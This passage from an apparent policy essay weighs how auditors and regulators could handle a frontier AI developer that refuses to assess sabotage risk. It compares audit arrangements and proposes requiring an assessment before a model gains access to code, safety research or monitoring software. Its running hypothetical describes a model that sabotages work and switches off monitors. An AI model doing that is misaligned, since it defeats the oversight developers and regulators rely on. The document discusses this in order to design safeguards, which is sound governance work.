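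The EU's AI Office can already have experts evaluate a model. The British power is broader in one useful respect, because it covers any matter on which the regulator could demand information. A similar power over AI developers could cover the monitoring software and the model's permissions as well as the model.

### No assessment, no deployment

Lawmakers could also forbid a developer to use a model until it has assessed the risks, as the EU's REACH regulation does for the sale of chemicals. A ban on sales is fairly easy to enforce because customers and competitors can see what is on the market. The model in the sabotage example never goes on sale, so a rule that applied only to public release would not cover it. Gomez and colleagues note that current outside checks largely miss the risks of using frontier models internally before release.

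A rule for internal use would be more practical if it applied when the model gains access to important systems. It could not apply the first time the developer runs the model, because the developer has to run it to test it. The developer could test the model in isolation, but would need a finished assessment before letting it edit the company's code, run safety experiments or maintain monitoring software. An auditor could use the access records to check whether the assessment was finished before the model got access. The developer might describe ordinary work as "testing", so the rule would also have to limit what a model could change during a test.

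Such a rule could cover internal use only if someone outside management could enforce it. A regulator would need the power to inspect access records and order the developer to withdraw the model's permissions. The American and European laws described earlier do not clearly require a finished assessment before internal use, though some would hold a developer to that requirement if its own framework included it.

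Customers also have some leverage. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require frontier AI audits when they buy AI systems. A government that buys the developer's public products could refuse to renew the contract until the developer had also assessed its internal models. This would put little pressure on a developer with no government customers.

The condition could cause long delays. METR's 11-week study of Anthropic took about 70% of the usual time between major model releases. If developers had to wait that long for an outside check of every model, they would lose much of the benefit of using it internally. They could shorten the delay by starting their own assessments during training, and regulators could allow limited use while the auditor finished its check. Management would also have more reason to press the auditor for quick approval, because each week of delay would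 cost the developer money.

In the sabotage example, the developer would have to withdraw the model's access to code and monitoring until it had made an assessment. The developer would then publish the assessment, with redactions, alongside the auditor's conclusion, and would be accountable for the assessment. In the second year, the developer would update the assessment for its new model, and the auditor would check it again, with no earlier work of its own to defend except its approval. The condition would need to set a minimum standard for the assessment, because a developer in a hurry might otherwise produce one as poor as many of the chemical companies' dossiers.

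### Choosing an arrangement

The table compares the four arrangements as they would work for the developer that refuses to assess sabotage.

| Arrangement | Auditor's independence | What readers learn | Pressure on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate kept as evidence | Well protected | Whether the developer's claim is sound, but not the estimate | Weak |
| Report in two parts | Good at first, but weaker if the auditor later checks the developer's own assessment | The breach and a dated estimate | Moderate |
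| Separate assessor and auditor | Well protected if a regulator appoints the assessor | An estimate and a check on it, if the law requires publication | Moderate, or strong if a penalty still applies |
| Assessment required before use | Well protected, apart from pressure for quick approval | The developer's assessment and a check on it | Strong if a regulator can enforce it |

Where a regulator can enforce it, the best arrangement seems to be requiring a risk assessment before a model gains access to important systems. Management then has to do the assessment itself, and the auditor can do an ordinary audit. If the developer still refuses, the model does not get access.

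The auditor in the sabotage example works under a contract and cannot impose this condition or appoint another assessor. Its best choice is the two-part report, which it can produce alone and which covers both the breach and the danger. If the contract forbids publishing an estimate, the auditor should still make one as evidence where it can, and publish its conclusion on the developer's compliance. Either report would also give a regulator grounds to act.

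### When the facts change

If the developer refused access, the auditor would have to leave out the estimate and report only an admitted breach and a disclaimer on the level of risk. The best arrangement would then be for a regulator to appoint an assessor under a power like section 166, because a court could order the developer to cooperate. The duty to help also covers relevant service providers, which for an AI developer could include the cloud company that hosts the model. If no regulator had such a power, the auditor could do little more than publish the refusal.

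If the danger is urgent, the two-part report would still be appropriate, but the auditor should not wait to finish it. For example, an auditor that finds in its second week that the model has been switching off monitors should tell management and the board the same day, and the regulator if the law or its contract allows. A rough estimate with the evidence attached would be enough, and the formal conclusion on the developer's duty could follow later.

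Appointing a separate assessor would probably take too long in an emergency. The FCA, for example, normally discusses the scope, cost and choice of reviewer with the firm before deciding to commission a review, and it may invite bids if it appoints the reviewer itself. Management, or a regulator with the necessary power, should first withdraw the model's access to the affected systems, and can restore it if the alarm proves false. The auditor can recommend withdrawing access but should leave the decision to management or the regulator.

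Finally, the developer might be willing to make the assessment but unable to. For example, a new company might have trained a powerful model without hiring anyone who could judge whether the model was sabotaging the company's work. An adverse conclusion on the duty to assess would still be correct, but the auditor should give the reason, because readers would otherwise suspect that the company was hiding something.

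In this case, the company should instead hire a specialist to help it make its own assessment, and a separate auditor should check the result. The objection to letting management choose the specialist is weaker because the company wants to know the answer. The company would still need someone able to question the specialist and accept responsibility for the assumptions. Until the assessment is finished, it should keep the model away from its monitoring software and safety research.

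A specialist would be little help if nobody had reliable methods for assessing sabotage. Management would then have to decide, without knowing the risk, whether to use the model, unless the law already prohibited its use.
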